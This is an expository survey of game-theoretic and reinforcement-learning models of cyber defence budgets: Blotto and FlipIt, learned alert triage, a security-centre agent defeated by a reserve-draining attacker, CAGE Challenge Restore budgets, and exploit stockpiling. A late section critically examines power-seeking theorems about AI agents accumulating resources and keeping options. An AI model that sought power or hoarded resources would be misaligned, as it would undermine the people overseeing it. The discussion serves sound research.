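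A real team usually can't exceed its budget even once. For equally valuable contests, this hard limit doesn't change the shares if the weaker budget is at least $2/n$ of the stronger one, where $n$ is the number of contests. With four servers the threshold is half, so the defender's 30% also holds in Colonel Blotto. Below the threshold, the hard limit favours the stronger player. Paarporn and Marden consider General Lotto a good approximation for ten or more contests.

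The formula has the same form as $b/(2a)$, the share of time that the slower player holds the machine in FlipIt. Both contain a factor of one half because the weaker side faces a uniform distribution. In FlipIt, the slower player's move is equally likely to fall anywhere between two of the faster player's moves, and in General Lotto, the weaker player's effort meets an amount that is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. But the FlipIt formula gives the result of any two regular schedules, and the players still have to choose their rates by weighing control against cost. The General Lotto formula gives the result of equilibrium play when the budgets are given and spending them has no cost, so it can't be used to work out how large a budget is worth having.

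### Which machines to give up

Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2015), in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, combine the timing problem with the budget problem. Their game resembles FlipIt, but with many machines and a resource limit on each side. The defender can restore at most $B$ machines per unit of time. Attacks take time to succeed, and the attacker can have at most $M$ in progress on average. Each restore or attack also lowers the payoff of the side that makes it. The attacker sees every restore, but the defender never finds out whether a machine is compromised. One example is a company that replaces its encryption keys on a schedule without knowing which have leaked.

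In the equilibria that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the defender restores each machine it protects at regular intervals. After each restore, the attacker either attacks immediately or leaves the machine alone until the next restore, because a delayed attack would give it less time in control.

A restore gains the defender the time that the attacker needs to break in again. Suppose machine $i$ is worth $r_i$ per unit of time, an attack on it takes time $\alpha_i$, and the attacker attacks after a restore with probability $p_i$. If a restore costs $C_i$, its net value to the defender is

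$$r_i \alpha_i p_i - C_i.$$

The defender uses its moves on the machines where this number is highest. In equilibrium, the number is the same for every machine the defender protects. If the defender leaves any machines unprotected, they are the ones with the lowest $r_i\alpha_i - C_i$, and the attacker takes and keeps them.

A defender with a limited budget may give up a more valuable machine first if an attacker can retake it quickly. Suppose a database is worth 10 per hour but an attacker can retake it in six minutes, while a file server is worth 3 per hour and takes an hour to break into. Restoring the database gains six minutes of use, worth 1, and restoring the file server gains an hour, worth 3. After a penalty of 0.5 per restore, the database scores 0.5 and the file server 2.5, so the defender would give up the database first.

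The ranking doesn't determine how many machines the defender abandons. Zhang and colleagues give an example with several equilibria, in which there are two machines and budgets are fixed. In one equilibrium, the defender restores both machines equally often and loses about 1.02 per unit of time, including the cost of its moves. In others, it abandons the second machine and loses between 1.13 and 1.17. A defender could therefore be stuck in one of the worse equilibria.

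There are also equilibria in which the defender doesn't use its whole budget, because the loss from another restore would equal the gain, not because it is holding moves back for later. In some of these cases, a larger attack budget lowers the attacker's payoff, because the defender responds by using more of its spare moves.

The defender does better if it announces its schedule first and sticks to it, as in FlipIt. Zhang and colleagues calculated such schedules, without training an agent, for five machines that differed only in value. Against an attacker with a small budget, the defender protected all five and restored the valuable ones more often. Once the attacker's budget passed a certain level, the defender gave up some of the less valuable machines and concentrated on the rest.

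### Learning which alerts to investigate

Trained agents have also had to allocate analysts' limited time. Intrusion detection systems raise far more alerts than a team can investigate, and most are false. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) describes a defender that learns which alerts to investigate while an attacker learns which attacks to launch.

In each 30-minute period, the defender can investigate alerts up to a total cost of $B$, and the attacker can launch attacks up to a total cost of $D$. Both budgets reset every period, and unused budget does not carry over. An attack fails if the defender investigates at least one of the alerts that the attack raised. Otherwise the defender suffers a loss that depends on the type of attack. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

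The attacker knows much more than the defender. It sees all the alerts, knows which attacks caused them, and knows the defender's randomised policy, although not the random choices in the current period. The defender sees only the number of alerts of each type. Tong and colleagues chose such a strong attacker because a less informed one could only do worse.

The main experiment used Suricata, an open-source detection system, on recorded network traffic containing seven kinds of attack. The recording covered only ten ordinary desktops, so the average number of false alerts was multiplied by 100 to imitate a larger network, giving about 92,000 per period. Each investigation used one unit of the defender's budget, which was 500, 1,000 or 1,500 units, so the defender could examine at most about 1.6% of the alerts.

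Some attacks were much easier than others to catch with a few investigations. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's average alert counts, gives the chance of catching an attack by investigating 20 random alerts of the type that reveals it best.

| Attack | Cost to the attacker | Loss if missed | Chance that 20 investigations catch it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infiltration | 52 | 1.4 | over 99% |
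| Port scan | 80 | 1.4 | 97% |
| Brute force | 120 | 3.6 | 96% |
| Botnet | 60 | 6.0 | 25% |
| Denial of service | 74 | 4.0 | 11% |
| Web attack | 62 | 2.7 | 7% |
| Heartbleed | 20 | 3.6 | 5% |

A sensible defender would spend a little of its budget on the alert types that reveal the first three attacks and most of it on the others. A defender that follows Suricata's built-in priorities would instead use up its budget on two top-priority alert types, which produce about 48,000 false alerts per period. Four of the seven attacks, including Heartbleed, raise no top-priority alerts, so they would always succeed against this defender.

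Tong and colleagues used the double oracle method, starting with policies that spread each budget evenly. At the start of each training episode, the opponent drew one policy from its current mixture. The process usually stopped after fewer than 10 rounds and almost always within 15.

An algorithm called DDPG-MIX trains the best responses. One neural network chooses an action, and a second estimates how good that action is, which is used to improve the first. There are too many possible sets of alerts to consider individually, so the defender's network outputs the fraction of the budget to spend on each alert type. The attacker's network outputs a probability for each attack, scaled so that the expected cost fits the budget. As in General Lotto, the attacker can therefore exceed its budget in a particular period, which makes it slightly stronger than its nominal budget suggests.

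Against a learned attacker, the learned defence policy had losses about 50% lower than a policy that spread the budget evenly over alert types. The even policy did much better than Suricata's priorities. Tong and colleagues tested the three defence budgets against an attack budget of 120, and attack budgets of 60, 120 and 180 against a defence budget of 1,000. The learned policy did best in all these tests, and also against two simpler attackers, one that spread its budget evenly and one that chose attacks greedily by expected damage.

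The even policy is as predictable as Suricata's priorities, because the attacker knows how much the defender will spend on each alert type. Its advantage is that it investigates some randomly chosen alerts of every type. In this experiment, leaving whole types unexamined did more harm than using a fixed split.

A second experiment used credit card fraud, with three attack types and defence budgets of 10, 20 and 30. It was small enough to include GAIN and RIO, two earlier game-theoretic methods that plan for a single period. When the attacker played its learned best response, the learned policy's losses were typically at least 25% lower than those of the alternatives, and GAIN and RIO sometimes did worse than the even policy. But a policy that prepares for the worst attacker can miss opportunities against a naive one, and against the greedy attacker RIO beat the learned policy by 8% with the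 smallest defence budget and 13% with the largest.

#### When the defender misjudges the attacker's budget

A real defender would have to guess the attacker's budget. Tong and colleagues trained defenders for an attack budget of 120, then tested them against attackers with budgets of 60 and 180. In the intrusion experiment, losses were only about 5% higher than for a defender that knew the true budget, and overestimating was slightly better than underestimating. In the fraud experiment, misjudging the budget raised losses by less than 10%. Guessing slightly too low was better there, raising losses by less than 3%, because a defender trained for a stronger attacker failed to exploit a weak one.

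As with any double oracle result, the defender's true worst case is higher than the reported loss if training missed a better attack.

*SAC-AP* (Chavali, Gupta and Saxena, 2022) gives some reason to suspect that DDPG-MIX could miss better policies. Chavali and colleagues repeated the study with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that also rewards the agent for varying its choices, which makes it explore more. In the intrusion experiment, the defender's losses were 21% lower than with DDPG-MIX at a defence budget of 500, 17% lower at 1,000 and 5% lower at 1,500. They were 30% lower when the defender expected an attack budget of 120 but the attacker had only 60. But Chavali and colleagues also trained the attackers with the new algorithm, and they don't report testing both kinds of defender against the same attacker, so some of the improvement could come from weaker attackers.

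The games in the alert studies only loosely resemble Blotto, since one attack can raise several types of alert and more investigation improves the odds without guaranteeing a win. Fewer studies apply learning to Blotto itself. Paarporn and Marden list four that use reinforcement learning, all with two players who allocate whole units over several stages and compete in separate contests. They identify closer integration with learning methods as an open research direction.

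### Blotto on a connected network

In the basic Blotto game, losing one server has no effect on the others. In a real network, an intruder can use one machine to reach another, so a machine's value depends partly on which others can be reached from it.

Suppose the four servers in the earlier example share a password, and an attacker that takes any one of them gets the rest. The defender now has to win every contest. For $n$ such contests, a defender with a budget below $nY$ keeps the system secure with probability

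$$\frac{X}{2nY},$$

which is 60/(2 × 4 × 100), or 7.5%. In equilibrium, the attacker puts everything on one random server while the defender puts the same random amount on all four. To have an even chance, the defender would need 400 units.

If the servers instead form a chain, and the attacker must win all four to reach its goal, the roles are reversed. With the same budgets, the attacker succeeds with probability 100/(2 × 4 × 60), about 21%, and the defender keeps the system secure 79% of the time. The layout of a connected network can therefore matter more than who has the larger budget. This calculation assumes that the attacker commits its effort to all four servers at once, whereas a real intruder can see whether the first attack worked before committing effort to the second.

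Zhang and colleagues also treat machines as independent, which they describe as a first approximation. Their ranking would be dangerous in CAGE Challenge 2, where the user machines have little value of their own but give the attacker its way in. A defender that abandoned these machines because of their low value would make the enterprise servers easier to reach. To avoid this, the $r_i$ in the formula would have to include the value of everything an attacker could go on to reach from machine $i$.

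#### An attacker with one target at a time

Blotto also allows players to spread tiny amounts of effort over every machine. The scripted attackers in CAGE 2 can't do this because they take one action at a time. *Beyond Arbitrary Allocations* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) studies a game in which one player can put effort into only a single contest per round, while the other can still spread its budget.

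In a worked example, three machines are worth a half, a third and a sixth of the total, and the attacker is the restricted player. If the budgets are equal, the defender keeps 70% of the value, compared with 50% in ordinary General Lotto. If the attacker has twice the defender's budget, the defender keeps 62.5% rather than 25%, because the attacker can win at most one machine and does best to concentrate on the most valuable one.

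Under the calculated strategy, a weak attacker with a quarter of the defender's budget targets the least valuable machine 55% of the time and the most valuable only 18%. These odds make the average value at risk equal on all three machines, so the defender gains nothing by moving effort between them. An agent trained against an attacker that always targets the most valuable server would have no practice against this strategy. However, the result applies to a single round, and an attacker that moves once per step can still take several machines over an episode.

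#### Gradual odds

A fixed split is dangerous in Blotto because an attacker who spends slightly more than the defender on a machine wins it outright. In many simulators, extra effort only improves the odds. A common alternative to the winner-takes-all rule gives a player that spends $x$ against an opponent's $y$ a winning probability of $x/(x+y)$. Yawning Titan's attack formula has this form, with the attacker's skill as $x$ and the node's protection, $1 - v$, as $y$, but it multiplies the result by the skill again.

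Under the simple $x/(x+y)$ rule, neither side needs to randomise. Each can divide its budget in proportion to the machines' values and announce the split in advance, and the other side's best response is to do the same. With 60 units against 100, the defender wins 60/160 of the value on average, or 37.5%, rather than 30%. Whether a trained defender that always divides its effort the same way is exploitable therefore depends on how the simulator decides who wins.

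#### Unknown budgets and visible defences

General Lotto assumes that both sides know the budgets. Suppose the defender has 60 units and prepares for an attacker with 100, but the attacker has 150. By the formulas above, the defender loses 85% of the value, compared with 80% if it had known the attacker's budget. If the attacker has only 50, the defender loses 55% rather than 42%. As in the fraud experiment, overestimating the attacker adds more to the defender's losses than underestimating it. But a large underestimate can be much worse. An attacker with 200 units could put 50 on every server, which is the most this defender ever puts on one, and win almost everything.

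Defenders also commit part of their budget before an attack, for example by hardening machines, and attackers can often see the result. In their survey of Blotto games, Paarporn and Marden describe a version in which one player places some of its resources publicly before the contest, and does best by dividing them in proportion to the machines' values. If the defender commits 30 of its 60 units this way and allocates the other 30 secretly, its share falls from 30% to about 21%. If it commits all 60, the attacker can put more resources on every machine, and the defender's share falls to zero.

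Hardening may still be worthwhile. The result measures only what the defender loses by making its choices visible and irreversible. The calculation values a unit of advance work the same as a unit of effort during the attack, but a patch that permanently closes a hole may be worth many hours of investigation later.

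## Saving for later: prudent reserves and hoarding

In the alert study by Tong and colleagues, the defender's budget reset every half hour, so it gained nothing by leaving any unspent. If unused budget carries over, the defender also has to decide how much to save. A team that uses all its overtime on a noisy Monday has none left for a serious attack on Friday, but it gets no protection from overtime it never uses.

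### What a saved unit is worth

A defender should spend a unit of its budget when the benefit now exceeds what the unit would add to expected results later. Let $V_n(x)$ be the damage that a defender with $x$ units can expect to prevent over $n$ steps if it plays as well as possible. With $n$ steps left, including the current one, using a unit to prevent damage $d$ is worthwhile if

$$d > V_{n-1}(x) - V_{n-1}(x-1).$$

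The right-hand side is the value of a saved unit, which is the difference in value between starting the next step with $x$ units and with $x-1$.

Suppose one intrusion occurs each day, and the damage it would do is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10. The defender sees the amount before deciding whether to use a Restore. On the last day, the defender should use any Restore it still has, which prevents damage of 5 on average. With two days left and one Restore, it should therefore ignore any intrusion that would do less than 5. The table gives the smallest damage that justifies a Restore.

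| Days left, including today | One Restore left | Two Restores left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6.95 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A saved Restore is worth less when the defender has more of them and when less time remains to use them. Always keeping two Restores in reserve is therefore eventually a mistake, because the second is worth nothing once only two days are left.

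Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, trained a defender to choose when to take each of a series of defensive actions. They proved that the best policy here is also to act when measurements from the network cross a threshold. Their learning algorithm uses this result, and it did better than leading general-purpose algorithms on the same task. However, the attacker followed a fixed policy, and the defender learned only when to act, not which action to take.

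### An attacker that can choose its moment

The intrusions in the example above arrive regardless of what the defender does. But an attacker that can wait may strike when it expects the defender to be saving, or after the defender has used up its reserve.

Suppose an attacker will strike once, either today or tomorrow. The defender has one unit of reserve and must commit it to one of the two days before seeing the attack. If it chooses the right day, the attack does no damage. Otherwise, the attack does damage of 1 if it comes today or 2 if it comes tomorrow.

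| | Attack today | Attack tomorrow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the unit today | 0 | 2 |
| Save it for tomorrow | 1 | 0 |

If the defender saves its unit with probability $s$, an attack today does average damage of $s$, and an attack tomorrow does $2(1-s)$. These are equal at $s = 2/3$, so the best policy saves two times out of three and loses 2/3 on average. The equilibrium attacker strikes today with probability 2/3, although an undefended attack does less damage today than tomorrow. A unit used today then prevents average damage of 2/3 × 1, and a saved unit prevents 1/3 × 2. Both equal 2/3, so the defender is willing to randomise.

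Whether a policy counts as hoarding depends on the opponent as well as the policy. A defender that always saves its unit loses 1 to an attacker that knows this and strikes today. It is hoarding against that attacker, because using the unit today would lose nothing. Always saving would be the best response, though, to an attacker that always waits until tomorrow. The exploitability of always saving is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. Always using the unit today is a worse mistake, with a possible loss of 2 and an exploitability of 4/3.

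### A test for hoarding

Leftover budget at the end of an episode is poor evidence of hoarding. At the equilibrium of the two-day game, the defender saves its unit and the attacker strikes on the first day in 4/9 of games. The defender then suffers the damage with its unit unspent, even though it played as well as it could.

A better test compares the trained defender with a best response to the same attacker. A researcher would freeze the defender, then train or calculate the best response with the same goal, budget and observations. If the best response holds back just as much in the same situations, the defender is keeping a prudent reserve. If the defender holds back more and scores worse because of it, the researcher still has to find out whether it has learned to save too much or has never learned what the unused action is for.

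The last step of an episode should separate these two explanations, because saving has no value there. A defender that has only been saving too much should spend what it has left if there is anything to gain, while one that never learned to use the action will probably stay idle.

| Behaviour | Compared with a best response to the same attacker | When saved units lose their value |
| --- | --- | --- |
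| Prudent reserve | Holds back no more than the best response | Spends where this helps |
| Hoarding | Holds back more and scores worse | Spends where this helps |
| Inaction from poor training | Holds back more and scores worse | Still does not spend |

Repeating the training with identical settings would provide another check. If half of the runs produce a defender that spends sensibly and the rest produce one that never spends, poor training is the more likely explanation.

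Nobody appears to have published such a test on a trained cyber defender. The closest evidence comes from an agent that rationed extra alert inspections and from defenders in CAGE Challenge 4 that had a budget of Restores.

### The Army Research Laboratory's alert agent

In *Dynamic Optimization of the Level of Operational Effectiveness of a CSOC*, Shah, Ganesan and colleagues (2018) developed an agent that decides when a security operations centre should call on extra analysts. They modelled the centre on one at the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Two Can Play That Game*, Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018) then tested how well the agent withstood an attacker that had learned to exploit it. The agent's four creators were among the five evaluators, so the test was not independent.

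In a normal hour, 1,919 alerts arrive and the regular analysts can inspect 1,920, so a burst of alerts or a few absent analysts can create a long-lasting backlog. The agent therefore has a reserve of 28,800 extra inspections to use over two weeks (336 hours). Managers and on-call staff do some of this extra work, and analysts do the rest in time they normally spend on tasks such as reports and training. The agent can use up to 2,400 extra inspections per hour, which would exhaust the reserve in 12 hours. It uses them in blocks of 60 because an extra analyst has to work for at least 15 minutes.

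At each hour, the agent observes the backlog $b$, the number of hours left $n$ and its remaining extra inspections $x$. Unlike the defender in the two-day game, it can see at least some of the problem before it commits anything. If it uses $d$ inspections, it receives the reward

$$-f(b-d) + q(x,n).$$

The penalty $f$ is zero for a backlog of up to 1,175 alerts, or an average wait of one hour. It then rises linearly to 1 at 4,350 alerts, or four hours, the longest wait the centre accepts. The other term, $q$, rewards the agent for unspent budget. It lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the number of inspections left per remaining hour.

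Shah and colleagues explain that $q$ helped the agent learn more quickly not to exhaust its budget. They left it out when they measured performance because the centre cares only about the backlog. But the agent trained on both terms, so it was rewarded for saving even when this did not reduce the backlog. For example, a backlog of 1,500 alerts carries a penalty of about 0.10 per hour. If clearing it would lose more reward from $q$ than it saved in penalties over the remaining hours, leaving it alone would be optimal under the training reward but would count as hoarding by the centre's standard. A fair test of this agent would therefore score both it and the best response on backlog alone.

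### Attackers with equal and larger budgets

The agent had trained against random changes in the number of alerts. For the evaluation, Shah and colleagues froze its policy and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The attacker could see the backlog and the defender's remaining budget, and could add alerts to the queue up to a fixed total. The FlipIt studies lacked this kind of exploitability test.

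The attacker could send 28,800 extra alerts in total, with a limit of about 2,057 per day, and it used each day's allowance at the start of the day. The wait stayed below two hours in all 500 test runs. Without the daily limit, the attacker sent them all in the first few hours. Even then, the wait never reached three hours, and it was under two hours 97% of the time.

An attacker with 10% more alerts did far better, even with a daily limit. The defender ran out of extra inspections before the two weeks ended, and the wait exceeded four hours 22% of the time across the 500 runs.

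The difference in budgets doesn't fully explain this result. If the defender had matched the attacker's alerts one for one until its reserve ran out, 2,880 alerts would have remained unmatched at the end. Adding the usual queue of 1,175 gives 4,055, just under the four-hour limit. Yet the queue was over the limit for 22% of the two weeks, or about 74 hours. Random variation in arrivals, absent analysts and wasteful use of the reserve could all have contributed, but Shah and colleagues do not separate their effects.

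This agent's known failure was running out of inspections while it still needed them, which is the opposite of hoarding. It could still have hoarded inspections in quieter conditions, where $q$ may have encouraged it to tolerate a backlog it could have cleared.

### What the minimax result guarantees

To explain why the agent had coped with an equal budget, Shah and colleagues described the contest as a zero-sum game. The defender's loss in this game is its highest value of $f$ at any time during the two weeks, because one intolerable backlog is bad enough even if the average is low. Neither side's reward includes a payment for saving. If $\sigma$ is the attacker's policy, $\tau$ is the defender's and $L$ is this worst penalty, then

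$$\sup_{\sigma}\inf_{\tau} \mathbb{E}[L] = \inf_{\tau}\sup_{\sigma} \mathbb{E}[L] = V.$$

The left side is the average loss the attacker can force when the defender replies to the attacker's policy, and the middle is the average loss when the attacker replies to the defender's policy. The two are equal, so the defender has a policy that keeps its average loss to at most $V$ against any attacker, even one that knows the policy. But this guarantee is of little use if $V$ is close to 1.

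How low $V$ can be depends on the budgets. Shah and colleagues analysed the case in which the regular analysts always work at the normal rate. Suppose that whenever the backlog exceeds a chosen level $B$, the defender uses just enough inspections to bring it back to $B$. Each added alert makes the defender use at most one inspection, so a defender whose budget is at least as large as the attacker's can't run out first. With $B$ at 1,500, the ordinary queue has at least a 75% chance of staying below that level for the full two weeks, in which case the penalty is at most 0.10. Even if the penalty is 1 in all other cases, the average loss is at most about 0.33.

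An attacker with 4,800 more alerts than the defender has inspections, an advantage of about 17%, can overwhelm any policy by sending 2,400 extra alerts an hour for 14 hours. Even if the defender uses its entire reserve, about 4,200 alerts are likely to remain, and the average loss is at least 0.95. The attacker with the 10% advantage falls between these two cases, so the theory doesn't show what the best defender could have done against it.

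The simple rule was less effective than the trained agent. With $B$ set at a two-hour wait, the attacker without a daily limit pushed the worst wait to between three and four hours under the rule, compared with two to three hours under the agent. Shah and colleagues also tried a more aggressive version of the rule, which cleared the backlog down to 1,175 each time it passed $B$, but this didn't improve the worst wait.

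### The attack that drained the reserve

The argument for the simple rule assumes that an added alert never draws more than one inspection. In the first experiments, both sides had to act in blocks of 60. Shah and colleagues then let the attacker add alerts in blocks of 30 and retrained it. The attacker learned to provoke the defender into using far more inspections than the added alerts justified. Once the reserve was empty, the attacker sent its remaining alerts, and the wait exceeded four hours 12% of the time.

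The more aggressive rule also ran out of inspections against this kind of attack, while the simple rule performed well. The two rules differ in how many inspections they use each time the backlog passes $B$, which suggests that the agent's mistake was to react too strongly to small increases.

Shah and colleagues retrained the defender with episodes from the new attacker, as in the double oracle method. The retrained agent was more patient and allowed a higher backlog on average. Against the attack that had defeated the earlier version, it kept the wait under two hours 95% of the time. They then trained more attackers against it, including some that could add a single alert at a time, and found none that did serious harm.

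This waiting was prudent against the draining attack, but some of it might count as hoarding against the original attackers, because a defender that nobody is trying to drain can safely clear its backlog sooner. Penalising the retrained agent for its higher backlog could easily make it vulnerable to draining again.

The attack also weakens the study's conclusion that the original agent was close to the minimax policy, which Shah and colleagues inferred from the first attackers' failure. The agent may have been close to that policy when both sides used blocks of 60, but it clearly was not once the attacker had more choices. The retrained agent has withstood a wider search for attacks, though reinforcement learning can still miss one.

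The model also assumes that every first inspection takes the same time. *A Machine Learning and Optimization Framework for Efficient Alert Management* argues that earlier research on alert management overlooked several causes of delay in investigations. Longer inspections would use up a reserve sooner than the agent expects.

### Unspent Restores in CAGE Challenge 4

The most direct figures on unused budget come from *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026). In CAGE Challenge 4, five defenders protect a larger network over 500 steps. Silva set a joint budget of 50 Restores per episode, because each Restore takes a machine offline. Defenders trained only on the security reward exceeded this budget in every episode, averaging 311 to 430 Restores depending on the learning method.

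One of these methods averaged 355.4 Restores. When Silva trained a version of it with the budget as a constraint, the average fell to 15.5, and only 0.3% of episodes went over the limit. On average, this version left more than two-thirds of its budget unused.

The training method gives some idea of what this could mean. It adds a price $\lambda$ for each Restore to the agent's objective and raises the price when the agent uses more than the budget $B$. When the agent uses less, the price falls, but never below zero. If $C$ is the average number of Restores, an ideal solution satisfies

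$$\lambda (C - B) = 0.$$

Either the defenders use the whole budget on average, or the price is zero and more Restores would not help them. With $C$ at 15.5 and $B$ at 50, the defenders had either run out of worthwhile uses or were holding back too much. Defenders without a constraint used Restores heavily, which makes excessive saving plausible, but they may also have wasted many of them. Silva's method also checks actions against the budget and blocks some, so part of the restraint may come from this filter rather than from the learned policy.

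A more elaborate version, whose observations include budget information, averaged 48.2 Restores and went over the limit in 13.8% of episodes. This information may have helped it use more of the budget. But it also had estimates of the attacker's behaviour and of rare, severe losses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the budget information. To test for hoarding, a researcher would have to let the more frugal defenders use a few more Restores in the same situations and see whether their security improved.

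### Would an optimal defender keep its options open?

*Instrumental convergence*, a general argument about AI systems, might seem to predict hoarding without any such experiment. Money, time and tools help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals might all try to gather and keep them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this argument for environments with certain symmetries, where most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. An unspent Restore is an option, so a defender might be expected to keep it.

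Suppose a machine is infected and the defender has one Restore. If it uses the Restore now, the machine is clean and nothing further changes. If it waits, it can either keep the Restore forever and leave the machine infected, or clean the machine later. Using the Restore now leads to one lasting outcome, and waiting makes two possible. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right],$$

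where $V^*_R$ is the best total reward the agent can get from $s$ under reward function $R$. It measures how well the agent can do in future, averaged over many possible goals. If each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1 and the agent barely discounts the future, its power is 1/2 after using the Restore, the average of one random number. After waiting it is 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

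Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking a reward function, swapping its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the resulting functions favour each action. If the three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign these values, and waiting leads to the best outcome in four of them.

However, two of those four make a permanently infected machine the best outcome, and nobody would train a cyber defender on such a reward. If the designer gives the highest reward for a machine that is clean now, the optimal policy is to use the Restore, whatever the count. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent pursues its own values, so we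 learn little about its behaviour from what it would do if those values were rearranged.

Even if the count applied, it could not predict hoarding, because the theorems concern optimal policies, and an optimal policy never holds back more resources than its goal justifies. At most, the theorems could predict that prudent reserves are common.

Trained agents are often not optimal, so they may still hoard resources. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing the parameters can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. But the extended results apply to most parameter settings, not necessarily to the one a defender reaches by training on a particular reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which takes the risk of power-seeking seriously, notes that Turner has since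 argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. Applying the theorems to a trained defender therefore requires separate evidence.

The results also depend on how the environment is divided into states. For the theorem to favour waiting, the options after waiting must include a relabelled copy of the options after using the Restore. Thorstad reverses a similar comparison by adding extra states to an example in which most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. He adds "Dreamland", a large group of harmless, interconnected states that the agent can never leave. By the same method of counting, most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland. Similarly, a simulator might distinguish ten versions of the clean machine that differ only in their log files, and let the defender choose among them. Using the Restore immediately would then lead to ten of the twelve outcomes, so by this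 method most reward functions would favour using it immediately. A sensible defender would value all ten versions equally, and the number of outcomes would then not predict what it does.

Turner and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the full state, but cyber defenders usually see only part of the network. Their other assumption is that the environment follows fixed probabilities, which can hold for a scripted attacker but not for one that learns from the defender's behaviour. In the two-day game, a defender that always kept its option open would lose more than one that sometimes gave it up.

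On the last step of an episode, using the Restore and keeping it each lead to a single final outcome, so the number of possible outcomes no longer favours either choice. If a trained defender still doesn't use a helpful action at that point, the value of future options can't be the reason.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, which is the claim closest to hoarding. Thorstad points out that they give little argument for it. He adds that finding something useful is different from being willing to do anything to get it. Most people have a use for more money, but very few would rob a bank. Similarly, a defender that keeps a Restore when doing so allows no extra damage isn't hoarding. Whether it hoards depends on how much damage it will accept to keep one, which can't be worked out from the theorems.

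Other general tendencies could favour spending. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow analyses agents whose desires are chosen at random and finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some tendency to preserve options. These tendencies can conflict for a defender with one Restore. Using it now to clean an infected machine has a fairly predictable result, while keeping it preserves an option whose benefit depends on whether another attack comes.

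## Stockpiling exploits and patches

A Restore that a defender saves will still work later, but an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of a software flaw, may stop working before its owner uses it. Somebody else may find the same flaw, and the software's maker may fix it. Using the exploit can also reveal it, because the victim can study the attack and fix the flaw. However, a stock of exploits can grow, unlike a budget.

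The size of a stockpile depends on how fast an attacker finds exploits and how fast they stop working. If an attacker finds $g$ exploits a year, uses none, and each remains usable through the year with probability $P$, its stock levels off at $g/(1-P)$. An attacker that finds ten a year, with 90% surviving each year, levels off at 100. If survival drops to 80%, it has to find 20 a year to keep the same stock.

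### When to use an exploit

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model an attacker that has one exploit and must decide each year whether to use it. The exploit's *persistence*, $P$, is the chance that it still works next year if the attacker doesn't use it now. Its *stealth*, $S$, is the chance that it still works next year if the attacker does use it now. The attacker knows this year's *stakes*, meaning what it could gain this year, but knows only the odds of different stakes in later years.

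The best policy is to use the exploit whenever the stakes reach some threshold $T$. Let $q$ be the chance that they do in a given year, $G$ the average stakes when they do, and $w$ the discount factor. The exploit's value $V$ is then

$$V = q\,(G + wSV) + (1-q)\,wPV, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{qG}{1 - wP + qw(P-S)}.$$

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, with $w = 0.9$ and $S = 0.5$. The table gives the exploit's value for each threshold at two levels of persistence.

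| Use the exploit when the stakes are at least | Value if $P = 0.8$ | Value if $P = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.36 | 6.36 |
| 2 | **6.60** | 7.02 |
| 3 | 6.52 | 7.50 |
| 4 | 6.02 | **7.69** |
| 5 | 4.95 | 7.33 |
| 6 | 3.08 | 5.71 |

The best threshold for using the exploit is stakes of 2 or more when $P = 0.8$ and 4 or more when $P = 1$. Using the exploit lowers its chance of surviving the year from $P$ to $S$, which reduces the attacker's expected future gains by $w(P-S)V$. This is the value of a saved unit again, adjusted for the chance that the unit expires anyway. The reduction is 0.9 × 0.3 × 6.60 = 1.78 when $P = 0.8$ and 3.46 when $P = 1$, and the stakes must exceed it for using the exploit to be worthwhile.

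Persistence and stealth both make an exploit more valuable, but persistence raises the threshold for using it, because an exploit that will keep is worth saving, while stealth lowers the threshold, because an exploit that survives use is worth using often. The best threshold also depends on how much the stakes vary. A criminal who sells stolen card numbers earns much the same every year, and so should use the exploit at once and for as long as it works. If the stakes are instead equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, with $P = 0.8$, the best threshold is 8. The attacker then acts in half of all years, compared with five years in six when the stakes run from 1 to 6.

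Axelrod and Iliev point to evidence that persistence was high. Over three years, researchers independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the hundreds of flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Their case studies are less convincing. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, probably had low persistence because it needed four zero-days to work, and it had high stealth because it went undetected for 17 months. The model recommends early use in such a case, which apparently happened. But Axelrod and Iliev estimated these qualities after the event. When they judged that China had cut off rare-earth exports to Japan too early in 2010, they treated this as China's mistake, not as evidence against the model.

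### Stakes, losses and timing

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, call the model an excellent start but object that nobody has defined its central quantity, the stakes, well enough to measure it. In a polarised political climate, they argue, every situation looks high-stakes. The model also draws each year's stakes independently, although crises usually grow out of earlier ones. And it leaves out what an attacker can lose when its target discovers the attack, such as the diplomatic damage after Germany learned that its chancellor's phone had been tapped. Paulson and Griffin worry that the model therefore encourages governments to attack early and often.

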